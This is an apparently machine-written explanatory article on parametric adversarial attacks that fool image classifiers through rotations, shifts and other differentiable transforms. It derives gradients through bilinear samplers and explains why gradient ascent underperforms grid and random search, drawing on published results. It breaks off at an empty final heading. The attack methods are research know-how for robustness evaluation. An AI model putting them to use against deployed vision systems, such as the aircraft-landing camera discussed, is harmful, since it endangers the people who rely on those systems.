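# Gradient ascent through differentiable image transforms: how parametric adversarial attacks work and why they miss the worst case

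## What an attack on transformation parameters is

A parametric attack tries to make an image classifier fail by changing only a few meaningful settings of an image, such as its angle or its position in the frame. It is one way to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model gives a wrong answer even though a person would still say the picture shows the same thing. Most research on adversarial examples concerns attackers who can change every pixel separately by a small amount. A parametric attacker cannot change pixels individually. They can turn, shift or brighten the picture, or move the camera, and that choice determines every pixel's new value.

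Rotating a photograph of a vulture slightly and shifting it a few pixels can change a neural network's label from "vulture" to "orangutan". *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) studied such changes on three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (very small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). It allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the image size (3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 pixels on ImageNet). Even when the rotation and shift were chosen at random within those limits, rather than by an attacker, the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network fell from 92.62% to 60.93%.

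### The maximization problem

A classifier f takes an image x and returns a probability for each class. Its predicted label is the class with the highest probability. The loss L(f(x), y) increases as the classifier gives the correct label y less probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability.

A transform T(x; θ) takes an image and a short list of numbers θ, the transformation parameters, and returns a new image. For rotation and translation, θ consists of an angle φ and two shifts δu and δv. With the center of the image as the origin, the transform moves the pixel at position (u, v) to a new position (u′, v′), where

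$$u' = u\cos\varphi - v\sin\varphi + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\varphi + v\cos\varphi + \delta v.$$

The attacker must keep θ inside an allowed set Θ, for example angles between −30° and 30° and shifts between −3 and 3 pixels. The attack is then the problem

$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta} \; L\big(f(T(x;\theta)),\, y\big).$$

The image, the network and the form of the transform all stay fixed, and only θ varies. The θ that solves the problem is the worst case for that image. The loss as a function of θ is called the loss surface. When θ consists of one angle and one shift, this surface lies over a rectangle.

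The allowed set also defines what counts as "looks the same". Engstrom and colleagues point out that visual similarity has no precise definition, and that the usual substitute, a small numerical distance between two images, leaves out many pairs that people find nearly identical.

An attacker wants a wrong label and uses high loss as a stand-in for it. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) notes that maximizing loss and causing a misclassification are related but different goals. Suppose that one setting of θ gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each. The loss is 0.92, but the label is still right. Another setting gives the correct class 0.45 and one other class 0.55. The loss is lower, at 0.80, but the label is wrong. This can happen only when the correct class has a probability below one half, so searching for high loss is a reasonable way to look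 for errors, though an attack should check the label at every point it visits.

### Projected gradient ascent on pixels

The standard method for problems of this form comes from the pixel setting, where the attacker adds a separate change to each pixel and no change may exceed a limit ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack. It repeats one update:

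$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\big).$$

Backpropagation, which computes derivatives through a network during training, here gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel. The attack keeps only the sign of each derivative and moves each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit. This method is projected gradient ascent, but it is usually called projected gradient descent (PGD) because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. PGD is a first-order method, meaning it uses the gradient but no higher derivatives.

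This could have failed, because the loss of a deep network is not concave in the pixels. A climb can therefore end on a local maximum, a point higher than its surroundings but possibly far below the highest one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, and repeated the test for several images. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, so the climbs had reached many different maxima, but their loss values fell in a narrow band without outliers. If all the maxima have nearly the same loss, a climb that reaches any of them does almost as well as one that reaches the highest.

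Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network able to withstand PGD should withstand any other first-order attack. They wrote that their restarts do not rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss; the experiments suggest only that gradient methods rarely find them. More steps and restarts did make the attack slightly stronger. On a network they had trained to resist it, 40 steps from one start left 93.2% of MNIST images correctly classified, and 100 steps from 20 starts left 89.3%. Their CIFAR-10 defense also held up in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which attacked it along with other published defenses and reported 47% accuracy, close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had measured against their own PGD attack. These results made PGD the natural first choice for attacking transformation parameters as well.

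### What changes when the variable is θ

A color image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 numbers, and an ImageNet photograph at the size Engstrom and colleagues used has 268,203. A rotation with a shift has only three, so the search space is small enough to enumerate, which is impossible with pixels. The small number is less helpful for gradient ascent. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that low dimension is part of the reason local maxima are such an obstacle. With three parameters instead of thousands, gradient ascent has fewer directions in which to leave a minor peak.

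The parameters also come in different units. One step size suits every pixel because all pixels share the same brightness scale, but there is no natural way to convert degrees to pixels. Plain gradient ascent is sensitive to the choice of units. If the attacker measures the angle in radians instead of degrees, the derivative with respect to the angle becomes about 57 times larger, and the same nominal step turns the image about 3,300 times further. Engstrom and colleagues set each parameter's step to one hundredth of its range. Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, use geometry to convert the units. They divide the angular setting by half the image's diagonal, so that one unit of rotation moves a corner by about one pixel, as one unit of shift does. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, that unit is roughly 0.36°. Other pairs of parameters can't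 be converted this way. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, attack a camera system for landing aircraft through the roll angle and a contrast factor, which have no geometric relation to each other.

Small parameter changes can also produce large pixel changes. At a sharp vertical edge between black and white, a horizontal shift of one pixel turns some pixels from black to white or from white to black. The pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 could change each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 256. Most transformed images therefore lie well outside the region where PGD is known to work well, and a network that is robust inside that region may not be robust to transformations. Engstrom and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained against pixel attacks. Under an exhaustive search over rotations and shifts, its accuracy was 1.20%,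 compared with 26.02% for an ordinary network.

Newer and larger models remain sensitive to such changes. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) shifted images by a single pixel to imitate a slight turn of the camera. In models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2, this significantly changed the representation (the list of numbers a network uses to summarize an image) for about 40% of test images. Some architectures are built to withstand cyclic shifts, in which pixels pushed off one side reappear on the other, but a realistic one-pixel shift still fooled them 11% of the time.

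### The gradient with respect to θ

PGD needs the derivative of the loss with respect to each transformation parameter, and the chain rule supplies it from two pieces. Let x′ = T(x; θ) be the transformed image. Backpropagation through the network gives the rise in loss for a small increase in each pixel of x′. The derivative of the transform gives the change in each pixel of x′ for a small increase in one parameter. The attacker multiplies the two numbers at every pixel and adds up the products:

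$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j} = \sum_{p} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_p} \cdot \frac{\partial T_p(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

The first factor is the same gradient that a pixel attack uses, taken at the transformed image. The second depends only on the image and the transform, not on the network. The sum runs over thousands of pixels, and positive and negative contributions can largely cancel. A parameter may therefore have a tiny derivative at a point where many individual pixels have large ones.

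The attack then proceeds as before, using this gradient to take a step in θ. It moves any out-of-range parameter to the nearest permitted value, transforms the original image again and repeats. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes this as a cascade in which the transform's output feeds into the target network and backpropagation runs through both. In that paper, the parameters are semantic attributes of the image.

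The chain can be longer if every link has a derivative. In Theau and Ducoffe's landing system, a network finds the corners of the runway, and a geometric solver uses them to compute the aircraft's position. The loss is the error in that position, in meters. The usual solver has no derivative, so they replaced it with a differentiable one for the gradient attack, after comparing the two on 1,000 images. Rotation poses a similar problem because it sends pixels to positions between grid points. A bilinear sampler, a layer that takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, makes this step differentiable.

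Four families of transform fit this scheme.

| Family | What θ contains | Size of θ |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and translation | one angle and two shifts | 3 |
| Flow field | a separate small displacement for every pixel | 2 per pixel, so 2,048 for a CIFAR-10 image |
| Color mapping | settings of a rule that turns old pixel values into new ones | from 2 upward |
| Differentiable renderer | the pose of an object, the camera, the lighting | 6 for the pose of one rigid object, more with other settings |

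Flow fields are the exception to the low dimension described above, which makes them a useful comparison. The simplest color mapping, which Bounja and Sakat treat alongside their geometric cases, replaces each pixel value x with (1 + c)x + b, where b sets the brightness and c the contrast. A renderer, a program that draws an image from a description of a 3D scene, allows changes that no operation on a finished photograph can imitate, because turning an object shows new sides of it. In *Strike With a Pose* (2019), a classifier recognizes a school bus in an ordinary pose, but in unusual poses it labels the bus, with confidence between 0.92 and 1.0, as a garbage truck, a punching bag or a snowplow.

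### Why the true worst case matters

Gradient attacks can be compared with two simple searches that need no gradient. Grid search runs the classifier on every combination of evenly spaced parameter values. Engstrom and colleagues used 31 angles and 5 values for each of the two shifts, or 775 versions of every image. Worst-of-k sampling draws k settings at random from the allowed set and keeps the one with the highest loss. With k = 10, it takes ten runs of the network.

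Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. Any real attack gives only an upper bound on it, because an image counts as safe whenever the search fails, even if a harmful setting exists. If 70 images in 100 have a harmful setting and the attack finds it for 30 of them, the reported robust accuracy is 70% and the true figure is 30%. Grid search has the same limitation in a milder form, because a harmful angle may lie between the angles tested, which are 2° apart when 31 of them cover 60°.

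Athalye and colleagues documented the extent of this error in the pixel setting. They examined nine defenses from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven appeared strong because their gradients were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. With repaired attacks, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Four of the seven, taken on their own, ended at 0% accuracy. One of their warning signs is that random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Parametric attacks can show this sign even when the model has no defense. In their work on aircraft landing, Theau and Ducoffe found that their gradient attack did worse than random search, and they warn of "overly optimistic robustness estimates".

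A weak attack also undermines training. Adversarial training chooses the network's weights to minimize the worst-case loss, so each training step first maximizes the loss over the allowed changes to an image, then updates the weights using the result. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the exact maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks are less smooth than the theorem assumes, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss still fell steadily in their experiments. However, when they trained with large pixel limits on examples made with a single gradient step, the networks learned to handle those examples but had no robustness to PGD.

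For rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues compared training on one random transformation per image with training on the worst of ten. Using the worst of ten raised accuracy under grid search from 32.90% to 52.76% on ImageNet and from 58.90% to 69.17% on CIFAR-10. Part of the ImageNet gain reflects a better model overall, since accuracy on unaltered images also rose by about ten points. Using the worst of ten made training roughly six times slower, and a full grid would have made it a hundred or a thousand times slower. They conjectured that a more reliable search for the worst case would improve the results further, but the first-order methods of the time did not provide one.

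## How gradients reach a rotation angle or a shift

Researchers first used the layer that makes rotation differentiable to improve classifiers, and only later to attack them. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) describes a module that lets a network straighten or crop an image before classifying it. A small "localization network" takes the image and outputs transformation parameters, a grid generator turns those parameters into a list of positions, and a sampler reads the image at these positions. During training, the gradient of the classification loss flows back through the sampler and the grid to the localization network, which learns to choose parameters that lower the loss. On rotated MNIST digits, a convolutional network with this module had an error rate of 0.7%, compared with 1.2% for an ordinary one with the same number of parameters.

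An attack uses the grid generator and the sampler without the localization network. The attacker sets θ directly and follows the gradient to increase the loss. Engstrom and colleagues ran their gradient attack through an open-source implementation of this module. The gradients are good enough for training, which averages them over many images, but an attack has to rely on the gradient for a single image.

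### The forward pass

For each pixel in the output image's regular grid, the grid generator computes the position in the source image from which that pixel's value should come. If it instead moved each source pixel to its new position, most would land between grid points, so some output pixels would receive no value and others would receive several.

The rotation and shift defined earlier move a source pixel to a new place, so the grid generator needs the inverse. For an output pixel p at (u, v), it subtracts the shift and then turns the result back by the angle φ:

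$$\begin{bmatrix} s_u \\ s_v \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} \cos\varphi & \sin\varphi \\ -\sin\varphi & \cos\varphi \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} u-\delta u \\ v-\delta v \end{bmatrix}.$$

With a rotation of 30° and a horizontal shift of 3 pixels, the output pixel at (10, 0), 10 pixels to the right of the center, gets its value from the source position (6.06, −3.50).

Jaderberg and colleagues write the map from output to source directly, as a matrix with six free entries that also allows scaling and skewing. For rotation and translation, three numbers (the angle and two shifts) determine all six entries. The coordinates in their paper run from −1 to 1 across the image, so an attacker who sets shift limits in pixels has to convert them. A shift of 3 pixels in a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image becomes about 0.19.

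No pixel sits at (6.06, −3.50), so the sampler has to construct a value from the pixels around it. The bilinear sampler uses

$$x'_p = \sum_{n}\sum_{m} x_{nm}\,\max(0,\,1-|s_u-m|)\,\max(0,\,1-|s_v-n|).$$

Here x_nm is the source pixel in column m and row n, and both sums run over the whole image. Each factor falls from 1 to 0 as the distance grows from zero to one pixel, so only the four pixels around the reading position have a positive weight. In the example, these are in columns 6 and 7 and rows −4 and −3. The two in column 6 each get a weight of 0.47, and the two in column 7 each get 0.03. For a color image, the sampler applies the same weights in all three channels.

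Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation*, point out that a sampler's weighting function could in theory cover the entire image, but backpropagation would then have to link every output pixel to every source pixel. For a 299-by-299-pixel ImageNet photograph, that means about 8 billion links per color channel, compared with fewer than 360,000 for the bilinear sampler. The bilinear sampler saves computation by using at most four source pixels for each output pixel, which limits the information in its gradient.

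### What the sampler's slope contains

The interpolated value changes along a straight line between neighboring pixels. In a row of three pixels with values 10, 50 and 20 at positions 0, 1 and 2, a reading at 0.25 gives 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20, a reading at 0.5 gives 30, and a reading at 1.5 gives 35.

| Reading position | Value | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 1 | rises from 10 to 50 | +40 per pixel |
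| exactly at 1 | 50 | no single value |
| between 1 and 2 | falls from 50 to 20 | −30 per pixel |

The slope is the difference between two neighboring pixels. It stays constant between them and jumps at the next pixel, in this case by 70. Readings at 0.99 and 1.01 have almost the same value, but their slopes have opposite signs.

The slope also doesn't depend on pixels farther away. Adding a fourth pixel with the value 200 at position 3 leaves the slope unchanged, at +40 for position 0.9 and −30 for position 1.1. If the loss rises with brightness, gradient ascent from 0.9 stops at position 1, where the value is 50, although a pixel two places away is four times as bright. In a full image, thousands of readings move together and the network combines them, so one bright pixel does not determine where the ascent ends. But each reading still contributes only a difference between neighboring pixels.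 Jiang and colleagues propose a sampler that estimates the slope from several random readings in a wider neighborhood.

The derivative doesn't exist at a position exactly on a pixel, so Jaderberg and colleagues use sub-gradients, which are substitute values for the derivative at a kink. Taken literally, their formula gives 50 at position 1, which is the pixel's value rather than either slope. A program that finds the left neighbor by rounding down gives −30 instead. When the angle and both shifts are zero, every sampling position falls exactly on a source pixel, so the unaltered image is a poor place to compute the first gradient. A random start avoids the problem because a random angle and shift almost never put a sampling position exactly on a pixel.

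Another way to read a value between pixels is to copy the nearest pixel. Jaderberg and colleagues include this option in their general formula, but it is useless for a gradient attack. In the row of three pixels, every reading between 0 and 0.5 gives 10, and every reading between 0.5 and 1.5 gives 50. The slope is zero everywhere except at the halfway points, where the value jumps and no derivative exists. A pure shift makes all output pixels jump at once each time it passes a half pixel, while a rotation makes different pixels jump at different angles. In both cases the loss changes with θ, but backpropagation returns zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point.

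Bilinear interpolation solves this problem, but it averages neighboring pixels and so blurs the image by an amount that depends on the sampling positions. This varying blur can create false maxima on the loss surface.

### The backward pass

The chain rule given earlier multiplied the loss gradient at each pixel by the change in that pixel for a small change in θ. With a sampler in place, that change has two parts: the slope of the source image at the reading position and the movement of that position with θ. The derivative becomes

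$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j} = \sum_p \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_p}\left( \frac{\partial x'_p}{\partial s_u}\frac{\partial s_u}{\partial \theta_j} + \frac{\partial x'_p}{\partial s_v}\frac{\partial s_v}{\partial \theta_j} \right).$$

The slopes come from the four pixels around the reading position. Let b be the distance from the upper of the two rows to the reading position, counted in pixels. The horizontal slope is then

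$$\frac{\partial x'_p}{\partial s_u} = (1-b)\,(x_{\text{upper right}} - x_{\text{upper left}}) + b\,(x_{\text{lower right}} - x_{\text{lower left}}).$$

This is a weighted average of two differences like those in the row of three pixels. The vertical slope has the same form with rows and columns swapped.

The movement terms follow from differentiating the formula for the source position.

| Parameter | Movement of s_u | Movement of s_v |
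|---|---|---|
| angle φ, per radian | s_v | −s_u |
| horizontal shift δu, per pixel | −cos φ | sin φ |
| vertical shift δv, per pixel | −sin φ | −cos φ |

A shift moves every reading position by the same amount in the same direction. The movement is negative at φ = 0 because when the picture moves right, each output pixel reads from farther left. A change in the angle moves each reading position along a circle around the center, by a distance proportional to the circle's radius. One degree moves the corner reading position of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.38 pixels and that of a 299-pixel ImageNet photograph by 3.7 pixels. The outer parts of a picture therefore tend to influence the derivative for the angle more than the middle, where the main object often is.

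Suppose the angle and shifts are close to zero and an output pixel lies 10 pixels to the right of the center. Its brightness slope in the vertical direction is +40 per pixel, and the loss rises by 0.002 for each unit of brightness. A vertical shift moves the reading position by −1 pixel per pixel of shift, so this output pixel contributes 0.002 × 40 × (−1) = −0.08 to the derivative for δv. A rotation moves the reading position vertically by −10 pixels per radian, or −0.175 pixels per degree, so it contributes 0.002 × 40 × (−0.175) = −0.014 per degree to the derivative for the angle.

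A second output pixel, 10 places to the left of the center, has the same slope and loss gradient. It also contributes −0.08 to the shift gradient, for a total of −0.16. But it contributes +0.014 to the angle gradient, which cancels the first pixel's contribution, because a rotation that lowers one side of the picture raises the other.

The sum is exact for the image the sampler produces, except at values of θ that put a reading exactly on a pixel or where the network has a kink. It may not hold outside a small neighborhood of the current θ, because the slopes change when the reading positions cross into new squares of four pixels.

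### The attack as an algorithm

With the derivative available, the attack on one image takes seven steps:

1. Draw θ at random from the allowed set.
2. Transform the original image with θ and run the classifier on the result.
3. Record θ, the loss and the predicted label. Stop if the label is wrong and the attacker needs only an error.
4. Backpropagate the loss through the network and the sampler to get one derivative for the angle and one for each shift.
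5. Multiply each derivative, or its sign, by the step size for that parameter and add the result to θ.
6. Move any parameter that has left its range to the nearest permitted value.
7. Return to step 2 until the steps run out, then report the recorded θ with the highest loss.

Step 2 always transforms the original image, because transforming the previous result would interpolate an already interpolated picture and add blur each round. Step 7 returns the best point instead of the last one because a gradient ascent step can overshoot a peak and lower the loss.

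Engstrom and colleagues took 200 steps, each one hundredth of the parameter's range. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) call their version spatial PGD, or S-PGD. It takes 5 steps from a random start, with step sizes of 0.03 for each shift and 0.3 for the rotation. They adopted these sizes from Engstrom and colleagues, and the numbers match one hundredth of the limits of 3 pixels and 30° if "range" means the distance from zero to the limit. If it means the full interval from −30° to 30°, the rotation steps would be 0.6°.

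The published descriptions don't specify whether each step uses the gradient itself or only its sign, as the pixel attack does. Engstrom and colleagues write that they take steps in the direction of the gradient. An earlier workshop version of their work, *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, calls the method PGD and describes local steps in the direction that maximizes the loss. Both phrases fit either rule. The documentation for the group's released code, MadryLab's *Adversarial rotations and translations for CIFAR10*, lists only two ways to search over rotations and shifts, a few random tries or a grid. It gives the number and size of gradient steps only as settings of the pixel attack.

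Whether an attack uses the sign of the derivative or its raw value strongly affects how far it can search. If the loss rises steadily by 0.01 per degree and the step size is 0.3, an attack that uses the sign turns the image by 0.3° per step, so 200 steps can cover the whole allowed interval of 60°. An attack that multiplies the raw derivative by 0.3 turns the image by only 0.003° per step, or 0.6° after 200 steps. Using the sign also removes the dependence on units, since converting degrees to radians changes the size of a derivative but not its sign. However, it discards the relative sizes of the three derivatives, so the attack can move in only eight diagonal directions, except in the rare case that a derivative is exactly zero. Near a peak, the attack swings back and forth by a full step.

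If S-PGD uses steps of fixed length, its five steps can change the angle by at most 1.5° and each shift by at most 0.15 pixels. The final transformation therefore depends mostly on the random start, which can be anywhere within 30° and 3 pixels. Yang and colleagues used this short search mainly to produce training examples, because a long search on every image would take too much time.

A rotation step also moves the sampling points farther in a larger image. In a CIFAR-10 image, a step of 0.3° moves the point sampled for a corner pixel by about 0.11 pixels, which usually leaves it among the same four source pixels. In a 299-pixel photograph, the same step moves that point by 1.1 pixels, usually to a different set of four, where the slopes that determined the step no longer apply. Smaller steps would follow the loss surface more closely, but the attack would need more of them to cover the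 same distance.

### Filling the empty corners

Rotating or shifting an image moves part of it out of view and leaves part of the frame empty. A 3-pixel shift of a CIFAR-10 image empties about 9% of the frame. Both Engstrom and colleagues and Yang and colleagues fill the empty area with black. The sampler's formula does this without an extra rule, because positions outside the source image have no pixels to add to the sum.

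Output pixels that read from the black area well outside the source image contribute nothing to the derivative, because the readings there are all zero and so are their slopes. At the image border, the value drops to black within one pixel. A border pixel with the value 200 therefore produces a slope of 200, five times the steepest slope in the row of three pixels. The border is also far from the center, and a change in the angle moves distant reading positions the most. The border can therefore strongly influence the derivative for the angle, although it has nothing to do with the object in the picture.

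A classifier might fail only because the rotation cut off part of the image. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by placing each image on a larger black canvas before transforming it, and they trained the networks on these padded images. In MadryLab's code, the canvas for a CIFAR-10 image is 64 pixels wide instead of 32, which leaves room for every permitted rotation and shift. Under grid search, a standard CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 6.55% on the canvas and 2.80% with ordinary cropping. On ImageNet, accuracy was 15.38% on the canvas and 31.42% with cropping. Cropping therefore can't be the main cause of the errors. The canvas still leaves a sharp border between the picture and the black background.

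Mirror padding does remove it by filling the empty area with a reflection of the image. Engstrom and colleagues found that networks trained with one filling lost considerable accuracy when tested with the other. Choosing one of the two fillings at random for each training example restored accuracy to roughly the better of the two separate results. Yang and colleagues add that a network can use black edges to work out how far an image has turned. Measured robustness to rotations depends partly on the filling, so comparisons between attacks are meaningful only if they all use the same one.

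### Searching for the smallest transformation

Two other methods search for the smallest transformation that changes the label, rather than the highest loss within fixed limits. Fawzi and Frossard's Manitest (2015) uses the size of that transformation to compare network designs and training procedures. Engstrom and colleagues credit it with the earliest observation they know of that small rotations and translations fool networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) developed ManiFool at about the same time as Engstrom and colleagues' work. ManiFool is a first-order method, but it works in pixel space and projects its steps onto the set of transformed versions of the image.

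That set forms a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. For rotations and shifts, it has three dimensions. The derivative of the loss with respect to θ measures how strongly the pixel gradient points along this surface, so both kinds of first-order attack use the same local information. They differ in how they measure distance. ManiFool uses geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path along the surface, which combines degrees and pixels into one number. Engstrom and colleagues consider that number harder to interpret than separate limits on the angle and the shifts. They also note that nobody knows how close ManiFool comes to the result of an exhaustive search, because it climbs the same uneven loss landscape.

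## How gradient ascent compares with plain search on rotations and translations

We don't know how close ManiFool comes to an exhaustive search, but Engstrom and colleagues measured this for gradient ascent on a rotation angle and two shifts. On three standard networks, gradient ascent found far fewer errors than a grid search did, and fewer errors than ten random guesses did.

### Three attacks on three networks

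Engstrom and colleagues used three networks that were ordinary designs for their time, and kept the usual training procedures. For MNIST, they adapted a small convolutional network from a TensorFlow tutorial. For CIFAR-10, they used a residual network, in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past that layer. For ImageNet, they used ResNet-50, a larger network of the same type.

Every attack used the limits on angle and shift given earlier. Gradient ascent took 200 steps from a random start, worst-of-10 tried ten random settings, and grid search tried all 775 settings in its grid. The table gives the share of images that each network still classified correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

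| Image collection | No attack | One random setting | Worst-of-10 | Gradient ascent | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 94.23% | 73.32% | 79.84% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 60.93% | 20.13% | 62.69% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 47.83% | 63.12% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10, the grid search lowered accuracy by 89.82 points and gradient ascent by 29.93, which is 33% of the grid's drop. Gradient ascent achieved 27% of the grid's drop on MNIST and 29% on ImageNet. Ten random guesses achieved 35% of the grid's drop on MNIST, 63% on ImageNet and 81% on CIFAR-10.

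Gradient ascent did worse than the random guesses even though it had more information and more computing time. It needs the network's weights to compute derivatives, while the other two attacks need only the network's outputs. Its 200 steps require 200 forward and 200 backward runs of the network. If both kinds of run take about the same time, the attack uses 40 times as much computing time as worst-of-10 and about half as much as the grid.

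Gradient ascent compares even less favorably with a single random setting. Each run starts at a random setting, so an attack that never moved would leave about 60.93% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly classified. After 200 steps, 62.69% were correctly classified. On ImageNet, gradient ascent lowered accuracy by only 0.27 points more than a random setting did. It made a clear difference only on MNIST, where it lowered accuracy by another 14 points.

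An attack that keeps the best point it has visited should rarely do worse than its starting point. The CIFAR-10 result may be partly chance, because the two tests drew different random settings. However, when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the random test in another experiment, they got 60.76%, only 0.17 points from the first result. The attack may also have returned the last point of each climb instead of the best one.

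Gradient ascent took 200 steps, each one hundredth of the range. If the steps had a fixed length, they added up to one or two full crossings of the allowed set, depending on what "range" means, so too short a path does not explain the failure.

The attacks may also have counted success differently. Grid search looks for any setting that produces a wrong label, whereas gradient ascent follows the loss. If the gradient attack checks the label only after its last step, it misses errors at earlier steps. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

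### Results on other networks

Engstrom and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten more networks, which they had trained without random cropping, with random rotations and shifts, or against pixel attacks. Ten random guesses beat gradient ascent on all of them.

One ImageNet network, trained on randomly rotated and shifted images, classified 65.96% of unaltered images correctly and 66.05% under gradient ascent, so the attack appeared harmless. This network is more accurate on randomly transformed images (68.60%) than on unaltered ones. Gradient ascent that starts at a random setting may never test the unaltered image, so accuracy under attack can exceed accuracy without one. This can't happen with grid search because its 775 settings include zero rotation with zero shift. Grid search lowered the same network's accuracy to 32.90%.

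Gradient ascent can also be misleading about which training methods help. Standard CIFAR-10 training crops images at random. Under gradient ascent, a network trained without cropping had 52.27% accuracy, about ten points below the standard network, which suggests that cropping provides useful protection. Under grid search, their accuracies were 1.86% and 2.80%, respectively, so cropping barely helped.

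Gradient ascent can also understate the value of a defense. Training on random rotations and shifts raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under gradient ascent from 62.69% to 85.92%, a gain of 23 points, but the gain under grid search was 56 points. Because gradient ascent overstated the value of cropping and understated the value of this training, subtracting a fixed amount from its results would not correct them.

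### Why random guesses do well

Random guessing succeeds when many settings fool the network. Engstrom and colleagues counted how many of the 775 grid settings did so for each image. Most images had only a few such settings, but a substantial minority had many. On MNIST, for example, about 10% of the images that the network had classified correctly fooled it in at least a fifth of the settings.

If one in five settings causes an error on an image, ten random guesses have an 89% chance of finding an error. If only one in a hundred does, the chance drops to 10%. The variation in this share between images also explains the CIFAR-10 result for worst-of-10. If a random setting had the same 39% chance of causing an error on every image, less than 1% of images would still be classified correctly after ten guesses, compared with the 20.13% measured in the experiment.

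Guessing misses more errors on MNIST, where the grid found errors on another 47% of the images. Many of these errors require both a rotation and a shift. When Engstrom and colleagues searched only over angles, accuracy was 70.98%, and when they searched only over shifts, it was 89.80%. Together, these searches found errors on at most 39% of the images. The combined grid found errors on 74%, so at least 35% of the images failed only when the attack changed both.

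In principle, a gradient should help most in such cases, because it could lead the search to a small harmful region that random guesses usually miss. Gradient ascent's improvement over a single random setting was indeed largest on MNIST, but even there it found fewer errors than ten random guesses.

### The shape of the loss surface

Engstrom and colleagues attribute gradient ascent's failure to the shape of the loss surface. They plotted the cross-entropy loss against the rotation angle and the horizontal shift for a few randomly chosen images. The surfaces have many local maxima with low loss, where gradient ascent can stop far below the worst case.

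Mądry and colleagues found that pixel attacks also meet many local maxima, but these had nearly the same loss, so it hardly mattered which one an attack reached. For rotations and translations, the maxima differ in loss, and the result depends heavily on the starting point.

The MNIST surfaces have fewer local maxima but large flat regions, which Engstrom and colleagues also consider an obstacle. An attack that uses raw derivatives nearly stops in these regions, while one that uses only their signs keeps moving, though the slight slope it follows may not lead toward a high maximum.

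The harmful angles are also scattered. For 50 images from each collection, Engstrom and colleagues marked every angle at which a network gave a wrong label. These angles often form separate intervals, so a network may fail at one angle, give the right answer a few degrees further on and then fail again.

Suppose a network fails on an image only between 11° and 15°. A grid with angles 2° apart tests 12° and 14°, so it finds the error. Ten random angles between −30° and 30° have about a 50% chance of finding it. Gradient ascent finds it only if the start lies on a slope that leads into this interval. If a low local maximum at 5° separates the start from the interval, the climb stops at 5°, however many steps remain.

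Yang and colleagues made a similar plot for 100 CIFAR-10 images and compared several training methods. The harmful angles were more fragmented for networks trained on both unaltered and transformed images than for networks trained only on transformed ones. The gaps between the intervals therefore depend partly on training.

The direct evidence for the local maxima comes from very few images. Engstrom and colleagues plot the loss surface for at most 15, with one image per dataset in the main text and four more per dataset in an appendix. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* adds surfaces for three MNIST images. The Engstrom plots also leave out the vertical shift. A point that looks like a maximum in two dimensions may have a way up in the third, so the plots could make the surface look harder to climb than it is.

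These plots show that low maxima exist, but not how often they stop an attack. Mądry and colleagues tested many restarts around one image for pixel attacks, but Engstrom and colleagues report no such test for rotations and shifts. Their explanation fits the results well, but they infer it from the shape of a few loss surfaces and don't trace individual runs of gradient ascent.

### What the padding tests cover

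The padding experiments described earlier ruled out cropping as the main cause of the errors, but they do not show whether the black edge also makes the gradient misleading.

On the larger black canvas, Engstrom and colleagues tested random settings, worst-of-10 and grid search. Worst-of-10 left 25.51% of CIFAR-10 images and 29.51% of ImageNet images correctly classified, so the canvas didn't protect the networks from random guesses. They tried mirror padding only on CIFAR-10, and only with random settings and grid search. Under grid search, a standard network's accuracy was 5.37% with mirror padding and 8.08% with black filling.

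The 8.08% doesn't match the 2.80% in the main comparison, although both figures appear to describe a standard network with the same filling. Engstrom and colleagues don't explain the difference. It hardly affects the comparison of attacks, since even if 8.08% were correct, gradient ascent would lower accuracy by only 35% as much as the grid does.

Neither padding experiment included gradient ascent, so the steep slopes at a black border could still contribute to its failure.

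### Tests on other data

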